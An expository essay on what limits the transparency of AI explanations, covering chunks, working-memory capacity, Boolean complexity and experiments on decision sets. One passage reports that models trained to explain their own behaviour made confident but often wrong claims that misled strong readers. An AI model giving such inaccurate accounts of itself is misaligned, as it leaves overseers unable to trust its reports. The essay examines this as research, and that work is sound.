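# What limits the transparency of an explanation: cognitive chunks, incomplete problems, time and complexity

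## What an explanation should deliver and how that is measured

Explainable AI is research that tries to make AI models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It is needed because developers train most modern models instead of writing them by hand. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and the result can be so complicated that even its developers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have responded with simple models that people can read directly, and with scores, charts and written explanations for models that are too complicated to read. Much of this work aims at accuracy, but an accurate explanation can still leave its reader unable to understand the model.

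A decision set is a model that consists only of independent if-then rules, which makes it about as open as a model can be. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares a decision set of 5 rules with one of 5,000. Every rule is visible in both, but at ten seconds a rule, reading the larger set once takes almost fourteen hours, and few people would remember the first rules by the end. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a list becomes daunting much sooner, somewhere beyond ten rules.

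### Explanation and transparency

An explanation of an AI system is anything given to a person to make a model's output or workings understandable. It can be the model itself, as with the five rules, or a post hoc account, produced afterwards. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to put an explanation into terms that a human can understand, but doesn't specify which human. *GFGE* (2026), a recent attempt to fit explanation methods into one framework, defines it as the degree to which a particular observer can derive a meaningful understanding, where what counts as meaningful depends on the observer's task and background knowledge.

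*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) identifies at least three uses of "transparency": the opposite of opacity, a label for models simple enough to read without help, and public access to a system's code. A bank that published its code would be transparent in the third sense, but most of its customers would understand its decisions no better. Fleisher proposes calling a system transparent when the relevant people can understand it, especially the people its decisions affect. One way to measure this is to test how well a particular person, given the explanation, can predict, check or question what the model does. Transparency in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the reader and the task as much as on the text.

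A reader's background knowledge affects what they notice in an explanation. Lage and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that relied on the model might have withheld that treatment. Someone who knows medicine sees at once that the association is suspicious, but other readers may miss it.

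The task also matters because people can have different questions about the same decision. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and finds that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They also expect one or two causes, not the complete list, and they expect the explainer to allow for what they already believe. A refused borrower may want to know why the bank accepted a colleague on the same salary. A regulator with the same documents wants to know whether the bank treats two groups of borrowers alike, and an answer that satisfies the borrower may be useless to the regulator.

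### One loan, several explanations

An invented example shows the usual forms of explanation. A bank scores applicants on three features, or input variables: income, debt and missed payments. The model adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income, and subtracts 3 for every $10,000 of debt and 4 for every missed payment. The bank lends if the total is zero or more. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed one payment. The total is 8 − 6 − 4 = −2, so the bank refuses.

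The numbers 2, −3 and −4 are feature weights, and they are the same for every applicant. Multiplied by this applicant's own values, they give +8 for income, −6 for debt and −4 for the missed payment. These products are feature attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to one output. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used both columns in an experiment with 340 people but hid the products during the test questions. The multiplication works because this model is a plain sum. For other models, a method has to estimate the scores. LIME, a common method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. SHAP divides the difference between this output and an average output among the features.

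An if-then rule for the same bank might be: if the applicant owes more than $10,000 and has missed a payment, refuse. An explanation in words might be that the debt is high for the income and a missed payment is on file. This is the easiest of all these explanations to understand, but it doesn't show the applicant how much would have to change. With the weights and some patience, the applicant can work out that either earning a salary of $50,000 or paying off about $6,700 of the debt would be enough.

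A local explanation, such as the attributions, concerns one output, while a global explanation, such as the weights, concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to want a local explanation when they need a justification for one decision, and a global one when they are doing science or looking for bias.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The weights match perfectly because they are the model, but the rule sometimes gives a different result. An applicant with the same debt and the same missed payment but an income of $90,000 scores 18 − 6 − 4 = 8 and gets the loan, while someone relying on the rule would expect a refusal. If the rule and the model agree on 90 applicants out of 100, the rule's fidelity is 90%, the level Rawshan and colleagues set for the explanations in their experiment. A program can compute this figure without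 anyone reading the rule, so it doesn't measure how easy an explanation is to read, and even a 5,000-rule decision set has 100% fidelity as an explanation of itself.

Perfect fidelity is not always necessary either. Critics of post hoc methods object that an approximate explanation is a rationalisation, since it comes from a different calculation and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely gain understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subject in places. That seems right, but it helps the applicant on $90,000 less, because nothing in the rule indicates when it fails.

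### Tests of understanding

Most tests of understanding assume that a person who understands a model can imitate it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once". In practice, the person must be able to take an input and the model's internal numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. He adds that it may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output, because a large model can produce an output in few steps. For example, a balanced decision tree for loan applications with 1,024 endpoints contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions, but each applicant answers only ten of them. A loan officer could follow the tree for every applicant that day without understanding it as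 a whole.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself. A linear model with enough features, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to find a change to the input that would alter it, such as $10,000 more income in the loan example. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, used a simpler task, verification, in which the person checks whether a given output is consistent with the input and the explanation. They admit that people ultimately care about other things, such as whether an explanation helps someone catch the system's mistakes.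 But performance on such tasks depends on what each participant knows about the world, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the explanation.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules about the tastes and illnesses of aliens so that participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. One rule calls for dairy or vegetables when the day is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or whenever the alien is calm. The experimenters recorded whether each answer was right, how many seconds it took, and how hard the participant found the explanation to use on a scale from 1 to 5. Response time reflects effort that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, someone who takes a minute to reach the right answer gets the same accuracy score as someone who takes ten seconds.

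People can score well on a simulation test without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that a LIME explanation normally includes an estimate of the model's output, so a person who sees it beside the test input can read off the answer. Their forward test therefore used different inputs for the explained examples and the test questions. If the model is usually right, a person can also score well by ignoring it and guessing the correct label, so all their tests balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs. They also required an answer to every question and measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations.

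Under these conditions, few of the five methods tested made a clear difference. LIME raised accuracy on tables of personal data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, and a method that explains by showing similar cases added about 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. The study had 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions with students, and its margins of error were around nine or ten points, so some of the other methods may help by less than the study could detect.

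Versions of the counterfactual test also differ. Hase and Bansal showed people an edited input and asked for the model's new output. Rawshan and colleagues asked people to make the edit themselves, which proved harder than forward simulation. People who had learned a wine-quality model through weights predicted its output correctly 72% of the time without the weights in view, but their edits changed the output in only 44% of attempts. The researchers attributed the difference to the need to reason backwards. Some of it must come from the scoring, because random guessing gets half the forward questions right, while the editing task has no such 50% baseline, since people must choose one of six features and change it by enough.

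Asking readers to rate an explanation is much easier, but their ratings are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct answers, although their data could not rule out a modest link. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, now an old language model, would answer a follow-up question. When people could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

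### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to actual use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. For example, loan officers decide on real applications while experimenters count how many of the model's errors the officers catch. Explanations written by people should serve as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, as the alien experiments do. It costs less and allows tighter control, but the simplified task differs somewhat from real work such as reviewing loan applications.

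In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a measurable proxy for quality and shows, without human participants, that a method does well on it. For rule sets, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists proxies such as the number of rules, the maximum number of conditions in a rule and the number of distinct concepts. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have supported the type of model or the proxy. Experimental support for length as a proxy is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) warns that shorter rules are not necessarily more interpretable, and that most of the studies in favour of simple models tested whether people could parse them rather than whether the content made sense given what people already knew.

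But experiments with people are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because some papers may include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five.

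Some researchers now use a language model in place of the reader in simulation tests, which gives a human-grounded design with about the same resources as a proxy. This substitution is risky. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that explanations changed the language models' answers very little. On several datasets, these models scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples, although always giving the true label would have scored only 0.5. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, an explanation that described dentists with words about teeth and dentistry received the same average score, 0.712, as one that offered words about professors and scholarship.

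The choice of stand-in reader can also reverse the result of an evaluation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on models trained to explain their own behaviour. The models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, but many of these claims were wrong. The explanations helped weak stand-in readers predict the model and misled strong ones.

### Where the list of limiting factors comes from

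None of these tests shows in advance which properties of an explanation, or of the situation, make it succeed or fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim would like to learn this from a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well a method worked for a task. A statistical procedure could then extract the few underlying dimensions that account for the results. But every cell requires an experiment in a real application, so they instead propose candidate dimensions in two lists, which they describe as incomplete.

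One list covers four factors related to the task. The first is scope, or whether the person needs a global or a local explanation. The second is incompleteness, which concerns what part of the problem is missing from the formal statement and how serious the gap is. For example, a bank may want fair lending but be unable to fully define fairness. The third is the time available, since a nurse at a bedside has less of it than a scientist with a dataset. The fourth is expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

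The other list concerns the method, and its central term is the cognitive chunk, a basic unit of an explanation. Chunks differ in form, so in the loan example a chunk could be a raw feature such as debt, a concept built from several features such as "overstretched borrower", or a whole past case. Explanations also differ in how many chunks they contain and in compositionality, meaning whether they build some chunks out of others. Chunks can combine in a simple way, as when more debt always counts against an applicant, or in a more awkward way, as when debt matters only below a certain income. An explanation may also involve probabilities, and it is unclear how well people understand those.

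Doshi-Velez and Kim also use "cognitive chunks" for experts' mental groupings, so the same page may hold fewer chunks for a doctor than for a patient. Lage and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a new intermediate concept that the rules define and may then reuse. "Defined concept" is a clearer name for this narrower meaning.

Both lists are hypotheses. The 2017 paper reports no experiment supporting any item and recommends testing each separately on simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim both later worked on the alien experiments, which vary the length of the rules, the number of defined concepts and the repetition of terms. The experiments do not test how people cope with probabilities or whether experts' needs differ from other people's.

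## How many units of information a reader can handle

The word "chunk" comes from research on memory. Someone who sees the letters CIAFBINSA briefly and has to repeat them must remember nine letters, or only three items if they notice the names of the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. A chunk is a group that a person remembers as one item and can separate into its parts when needed. Working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate information during a task, has room for only a few chunks. Some researchers have used this to set a limit on the size of explanations, usually citing the number seven.

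### What the experiments on capacity measured

The number seven comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (a different Miller reviewed research on explanation in 2018). He discussed experiments in which people heard a list at one item a second and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable English words. A word picked from a list of 1,000 carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have remembered far fewer than five words. Miller concluded that the number of items limits immediate memory, almost regardless of how much information each item contains.

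Miller put less weight on the number itself. A similar number turned up when people had to identify a tone by pitch, but he argued that this was a different kind of limit and suspected that the similarity was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

People who hear a list can group the items or silently rehearse them, so they may repeat more items than they can hold separately. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected results from tasks that prevent this and found an average limit of about four chunks, with a range of three to five. In some of these tasks, people repeat a single word while they take in the list, so they can't rehearse it. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe the limit as still debated and ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four units with a rival model's seven.

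Both figures describe how much people can hold in memory. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues studied how many variables a person can consider together, which is closer to what reading a model involves. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. In a lender's model, for example, a two-way interaction might be that debt counts against people with low incomes but not against people with high incomes. In a three-way interaction, this difference might exist only for people who have missed a payment. The reader has to consider all the variables in an interaction at once.

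Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland (2005), their confidence also fell, and an overloaded worker may revert to a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

This limit applies only to variables that interact. Four features that all change one another's effects may already be too many. The bank's points model from the loan example is a plain sum, so a reader can work out the points for income, then debt, then missed payments, while remembering only a running total. Ten features in a sum take longer than three, but the reader never has to think about all ten at once.

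### Two meanings of "cognitive chunk"

The broad and narrow uses of "cognitive chunk" can give quite different counts for the same explanation. Suppose a bank explains that an applicant is "overstretched" if they owe more than $10,000 and earn less than $30,000, and that it refuses overstretched applicants who have missed a payment. Lage and colleagues count only defined concepts, so they would find one cognitive chunk, "overstretched". Doshi-Velez and Kim's broader definition gives at least three, the raw features of debt, income and missed payments, and four if "overstretched" also counts. A finding that extra cognitive chunks slow readers down is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers added. Adding a defined concept might even make reading easier, since Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that such abstractions can limit what a person needs to process at one time.

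Neither count measures chunks as psychologists use the term. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. These associations are stored in the reader's long-term memory, and someone who has just encountered the term "overstretched" has not formed them yet.

Miller reports an experiment by Sidney Smith that gives some idea of how much practice recoding takes. Smith taught 20 people to recode binary digits in groups. One scheme turns 101 000 100 111 001 110 into 5 0 4 7 1 6, which is short enough to remember. After five or ten minutes of study, people could repeat longer strings than before, but the gain was smaller than calculated. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while they are still working on the last one. Smith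 then drilled himself much more thoroughly and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

A defined concept probably works similarly. At first it adds to the load, because the reader has to remember a new name and its meaning, and it becomes worthwhile only after enough use. The alien experiments measured this trade-off partly through response times.

### One clinical rule, two readers

The number of chunks also depends on the reader. For example, a hospital's model might contain this rule: if blood glucose is above 11, blood ketones are above 3 (both in millimoles per litre) and blood pH is below 7.3, predict an emergency admission. A novice has to keep track of at least six items, three unfamiliar measurements and their cut-offs, and also remember that pH is the one that must be low. A doctor recognises diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which the blood becomes acidic.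 This is one chunk for the doctor, who knows the three measurements and their approximate cut-offs from medical training. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper on chat interfaces for data analysis, describes the same ability in chess, where a master sees familiar configurations instead of 32 separate pieces.

The doctor has this advantage only because the three conditions belong to one diagnosis. If the rule combined high glucose with a wrist fracture and an appointment on a Tuesday, the doctor would have to remember three separate conditions like anyone else. A learning algorithm selects conditions because they fit the data, so its rules may not match a diagnosis.

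Chunking could also mislead an expert. If the model's cut-off for pH were 7.0 instead of 7.3, a doctor who remembered the rule as "ketoacidosis" might later recall the textbook value. Miller similarly says that eyewitnesses' errors follow from the way they recoded the event. A novice recalling the rule from memory seems more likely to mix up its parts, and might attach the cut-off for ketones to glucose. In Oberauer's (2019) experiments in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, people made more errors as lists of words grew longer, and they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list.

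Sometimes a hint is enough to create a chunk. *A Theoretical Framework for Physics Education Research* describes a string of digits that is easy to remember for people who see it as a series of years. People who don't notice the years find it as hard to remember as any other string, until somebody points them out. Similarly, the words "diabetic ketoacidosis" beside the rule would help a nurse who knows the condition but had not recognised it in the numbers. They would do little for a reader who has never heard of it.

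Chunks are hard to count. Gilchrist (2015) treats their measurement as a continuing issue in *How should we measure chunks?*, and Cowan notes that few researchers have tried to measure them directly. Timing offers one clue, because people recite the items within a chunk quickly and pause between chunks. This method requires testing people, and counting the features or rules on a page does not measure chunks.

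### Why structure matters as well as number

Two explanations can contain the same units and still differ in difficulty. Suppose one bank approves applicants who have a high income and some debt, or a high income and no debt. Another bank approves applicants who have a high income and some debt, or a low income and no debt. Each bank has two rules, and each rule has two conditions about the same two features. But debt makes no difference at the first bank, so its policy can be shortened to "approve anyone with a high income", while the second bank's policy cannot be shortened.

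In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman tested whether this difference predicts how hard a concept is to learn. His measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest logical formula for the concept. In the formulas below, a stands for a high income, b for some debt, a plus sign for "or" and a prime for "not". The first policy is ab + ab′ = a(b + b′) = a, which has a complexity of 1. The second is ab + a′b′, which has a complexity of 4.

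Feldman's participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples of an invented species. Participants then classified the amoebas one at a time from memory. Across 41 types of concept and 215 people, accuracy fell as the concepts became more complex.

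Six of these types are especially informative because they are all the same size. Each picks out four of eight objects that vary in three features, so a full listing always takes 12 mentions of a feature. Their shortest formulas have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. These lengths match the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961, including the rough tie between the middle three types.

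Feldman found that people also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples". Together, this labeling and complexity accounted for only about half of the variance in performance. His task also differs from reading an explanation, because participants had to find a pattern in a set of cases, while the reader of a decision set is given the rules. The result is still a good reason to simplify a set of rules as far as possible before counting its conditions.

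### From a memory span to a limit on length

Researchers have long used Miller's number, seven plus or minus two, to limit the size of models. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early program that learned chess endgame strategies and defined each concept in no more than that many clauses.

The number still appears in papers from 2026. *The Keyhole Effect* cites Miller's seven and Cowan's four, and argues that filters, charts and intermediate findings all compete for the same few slots in working memory when people analyse data through a chat interface. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, criticise explanations that rank dozens of features. They argue that people have to read a table row with 500 columns one value at a time, which rapidly exceeds the "7±2 limit of working memory".

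But the experiments behind these numbers tested people on material that was no longer in front of them. Cowan excludes procedures in which a visual display stays in view while people respond, because they can report what they remember, then look again and memorize more. A loan officer with a printed decision set can also look again, reading a condition, checking it against the applicant and moving on while remembering little more than the result so far. An officer with a memory span of seven can therefore still read a set of fifty rules, though checking them all may take a long time.

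The limit matters much more for people who can't look back at the explanation. A doctor who read about a model last month and now has to judge its output at the bedside relies on memory. So did the participants in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, who answered test questions with the explanations hidden. Someone who wants to understand a model as a whole also relies on memory, even with the explanation in front of them, because comparing rule 3 with rule 40 means remembering one while reading the other.

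Neither seven nor four chunks is a suitable cap. Both may be too low for an expert, who can fit several conditions into one chunk, and too high for a reader working through a rule from memory, because the intermediate results take up some of the same space. Cowan excludes tasks in which people have to store intermediate results as well as the list itself. In one such task, people compare each new item with an earlier one in the series, which is difficult even when the earlier item is only three places back.

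*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports nearly 3,000 judgments by 390 people about machine-learned rules in four domains. People did not find shorter rules more convincing, and in two of the domains they had a weak preference for longer ones. This doesn't rule out a limit on how well people can apply or remember a rule.

Karolczak and Stefanowski call for experiments on how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time, which would give explanations of tabular data a counterpart to Miller's 7±2 rule. In the meantime, they propose grouping features into concepts that they expect readers to handle as single units. For example, "financial instability" would stand for an income between $15,000 and $25,000 combined with a debt above $5,000. Expecting this seems optimistic for a reader who is new to the concept, given how much practice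 Smith's recoding took, and they acknowledge that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

### The cognitive window

For Ai and colleagues, the limit depends on the rules and the task as well as on the reader. They consider rules that a program has learned and that people then study to do the task themselves. They define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who have studied it minus the accuracy of people who have not. If the difference is negative, the explanation is harmful. They conjecture that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", with one limit on the size of the rules and another on the effort of applying them.

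The size limit is based on the idea that learning a set of rules means searching for it among all the sets that could be built from the same parts. Ai and colleagues put the number of possible sets at mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ, where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts that can fill them, j is the maximum number of conditions in a rule and n is the total number of rules. In their experiment m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two rules allow about a thousand combinations, four about a million, and seven about 34 billion. The limit for a group of people is the value of this formula when n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can comprehend. The conjecture is that a search larger than this limit does harm.

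The effort limit compares the effort of applying the learned rules with that of solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimate the mental effort of applying the rules by adding up the symbols a computer would handle while running them. A board with nine squares scores 10, and working out one legal move scores 34. They make the same estimate for a solution that uses only knowledge of how to move and what counts as a win. If the learned rules take as much effort as this solution or more, people should gain nothing from studying them.

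Ai and colleagues first tried noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on three groups of people and found no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game too well. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants looked for the best move in 15 positions, trained on nine examples with the correct answers, and then tried another 15 positions. During training, half of them also received explanations in words and pictures.

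The explanations used the idea of a pair, which is two places on a winning line with the third still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. This rule is short and saves the player from checking every possible reply, but the strategy for winning in three moves takes seven clauses.

The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 with explanations and 29 without, all with middling scores at the start. The explanations helped with two-move wins, where a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They made no clear difference to one-move wins. That fits the effort limit, because applying the learned rule for an immediate win takes no less effort than just looking for one. On three-move wins the two groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse after studying them, a result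 that chance would produce only about 0.5% of the time. Ai and colleagues think these participants had learned only part of the strategy.

This is decent evidence that a correct explanation can do harm, but much weaker evidence for the formula. Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe their strategies. The descriptions rarely covered more than two clauses in the online group or four in a small group of students, and Ai and colleagues used these numbers as the values of n. They therefore set the size limit using the same experiment that was supposed to test it. Only the seven-clause strategy exceeded the limit, and it was for the hardest questions, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of difficulty. The comparison among students included only nine people, two of whom received no explanations, and showed no significant effect.

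The participants also had to answer the final questions without the explanations in front of them, so the experiment did not test whether the seven clauses would have harmed players who could look back at them. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a long strategy in smaller parts, starting with short sub-goals that are easy to carry out.

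## Longer rules and new concepts: what the experiments found

In the alien experiments, unlike the Island Game, the rules stayed on the screen while people answered. So the experiments measured the effort of reading and applying an explanation more than the effort of remembering it. Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of complexity slow readers down most. A designer can push a learning algorithm toward fewer rules, shorter rules or rules that overlap less, but each restriction may make the model less accurate, so it makes sense to impose only those that help readers.

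### Six experiments with invented rules

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In three experiments, participants read that a machine learning system had worked out what individual aliens like to eat in various settings, such as at weekends. In the other three, the system had matched drugs to aliens' symptoms. A mistake about food would only be unpleasant, but a mistake about medicine could be fatal. The rules in both stories had the same logical structure but used different words.

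Each question included some observations about one alien, the rules, and a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods count as grains. In the simulation task, participants chose a food or drug that would suit the alien. In the verification task, they checked whether a suggested food or drug would suit it. In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one observation, such as "anxious" in place of "hoarse", and judged whether the change would turn the suggestion from right to wrong or vice versa.

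One pair of experiments, a recipe version and a clinical version, varied the size of the decision set. The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with one rule per line. Each rule's output, which names the foods or drugs, had 2 or 5 terms ("dairy or vegetables" has two). Another pair varied how often the alien's observations appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

The remaining pair varied the number of defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether they had names. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues' 2018 report on an earlier version of the experiments, one line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule recommends certain foods when it is the weekend and windy. Without the name, the later rule would contain the whole definition in place of "windy".

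The 2019 results include only 367 of the 900 recruits. Everyone got up to two sets of three practice questions, and the researchers dropped anyone who never answered a whole set correctly. They also dropped six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question.

### What each addition cost

The researchers used a regression to estimate how many seconds each change added to the response time. They counted only correct answers, and they measured each time against the participant's own average so that slow readers would not distort the result. The table gives these estimates and each change's effect on participants' difficulty ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

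| Change to the decision set | Seconds, clinical | Seconds, recipe | Difficulty, clinical | Difficulty, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.17* | +1.01 | +0.05* | +0.05* |
| One more term in each output | +2.35* | +1.57 | +0.12* | +0.12* |
| One more concept | +6.04* | +5.88* | +0.18* | +0.25* |
| Concepts left unnamed | −13.00* | −7.93* | −0.23* | −0.12 |
| One more repetition | +1.90 | +0.88 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

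Going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds (4 × 6.04) in the clinical story and almost the same in the recipe story. Going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 9 seconds (8 × 1.17) in the clinical story and 8 (8 × 1.01) in the recipe story. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts matter most, then size, and that repetition matters relatively little. They point out that earlier work on decision sets tried to reduce overlap between rules, which is much the same as reducing repetition, and suggest paying more attention to length and to how a model introduces concepts.

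According to the paper's text, size had a significant effect on response time in the recipe experiments, but its table shows this in the clinical experiments instead. Both size effects have p-values below 0.0001 in the clinical experiments, but 0.0032 and 0.0378 in the recipe experiments, which are not significant after correction for 66 tests. The table is the better guide because it contains the estimates. The text also reverses the recipe and clinical results for how difficult people found unnamed concepts, so somebody probably swapped the labels in either the text or the table. How large the effects are doesn't depend on which labels are right.

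A line and a concept are not equivalent, though. In their technical report, Lage and colleagues explain that participants needed every concept to reach the answer. In the experiments on size, each input appeared three times however long the decision set was, so extra lines gave participants more to search through but no more mentions of the observations they had to check. Each named concept also took up a line in addition to the four lines of rules, so the six seconds for a concept include some of the time added by a longer page.

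The ranking also looks different in the 2018 version, which tested only verification and had 100 recruits for each of six experiments. Narayanan and colleagues found that each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the recipe story and 3.3 in the clinical one, about three times as much as in 2019. Each extra concept added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds. At those rates, going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 30 seconds in the recipe story and 26 in the clinical one, while going from one concept to five adds about 34 and 18, so lines and concepts have roughly equal effects over these ranges. The finding that both slow people down is solid, but whether concepts matter more than size depends on how the researchers built the rules and on the range they tried.

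Repetition may slow people down slightly. In the 2018 version, each repetition added 2.4 seconds in the recipe story, which was statistically significant, and 2.1 seconds in the clinical story, which was not. The 2019 estimates are lower but too imprecise to rule out an increase of two or three seconds.

### Why names slowed people down

Lage and colleagues found that people answered 13 seconds faster in the clinical story and 8 seconds faster in the recipe story when the rules spelled out each concept's conditions in full instead of using a name for it. They had expected names to save time by replacing long conditions. Narayanan and colleagues had already found gaps of 12 and 15 seconds in 2018.

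If an alien is coughing at the weekend and the rule contains the full phrase, a participant can scan for "coughing" and find the rule that matters. When the rule contains only "windy", the participant has to find "coughing" in the definition and then search the rules for "windy". Lage and colleagues offer two possible reasons why definitions put participants at a disadvantage: they may make a decision set harder to scan, and people may prefer to work out the answer in one long line rather than two short ones. They suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage.

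The extra lines could also explain part of the gap. The decision sets had three concepts on average, so the named versions were about three lines longer. Those lines account for 3 of the 8 to 13 seconds at the 2019 rate of about one second a line, and for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds at the 2018 rates. Narayanan and colleagues agreed that the extra lines contributed but thought the effect was too large for the lines to explain all of it.

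Names had little chance to be useful in these experiments. Each named concept appeared in only two places in the rules, and every question involved a different alien with different preferences, so participants had no reason to learn what "windy" meant. The names were also arbitrary. Lage and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. They recommend testing whether their own result holds when a concept is more familiar or appears more often.

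The result is good evidence against coining a term in an explanation that someone will read only once. An applicant who gets a letter from a bank would probably do better with "you owe more than $10,000 and earn less than $30,000" than with "you are overstretched" and a definition elsewhere on the page. The result is much weaker evidence against coining a term for loan officers who use it every day.

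### Accuracy, screening and artificial tasks

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 experiments. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which made accuracy the main goal and speed secondary. People who found a question hard could take longer and still get it right. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower because people guessed. Screening with practice questions must also have kept accuracy high, since it had already removed most people who made mistakes.

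The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions in the clinical story, and less than a fifth as high in the recipe story. Counterfactual questions also took 21 seconds longer in the clinical story and 14 seconds longer in the recipe story, which is more time than adding eight lines to the rules added.

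In the clinical story used in the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly as lines were added but rose slightly as concepts were added, and both trends were statistically significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity lead people to think more slowly and carefully, although their experiments could not test this.

The 2019 screening removed 59% of the recruits. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too hard. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have helped and that they designed the tasks for expert users. The people who remained could already work with formal rules, and more than 90% of them lived in the United States or Canada. The public would presumably need more time and make more mistakes. Comparisons between levels of a factor are more trustworthy than the absolute times, because each participant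 saw every level of the factor in their experiment.

Lage and colleagues wrote one decision set for each combination of levels and used the same logical structures in the recipe and clinical stories. This is a good way to test whether the story matters, and the close agreement between the two sets of results suggests it matters little. But if the five-concept set happened to be awkward for a reason other than its number of concepts, it would have been awkward in both stories. A stronger test would use many different decision sets of each size.

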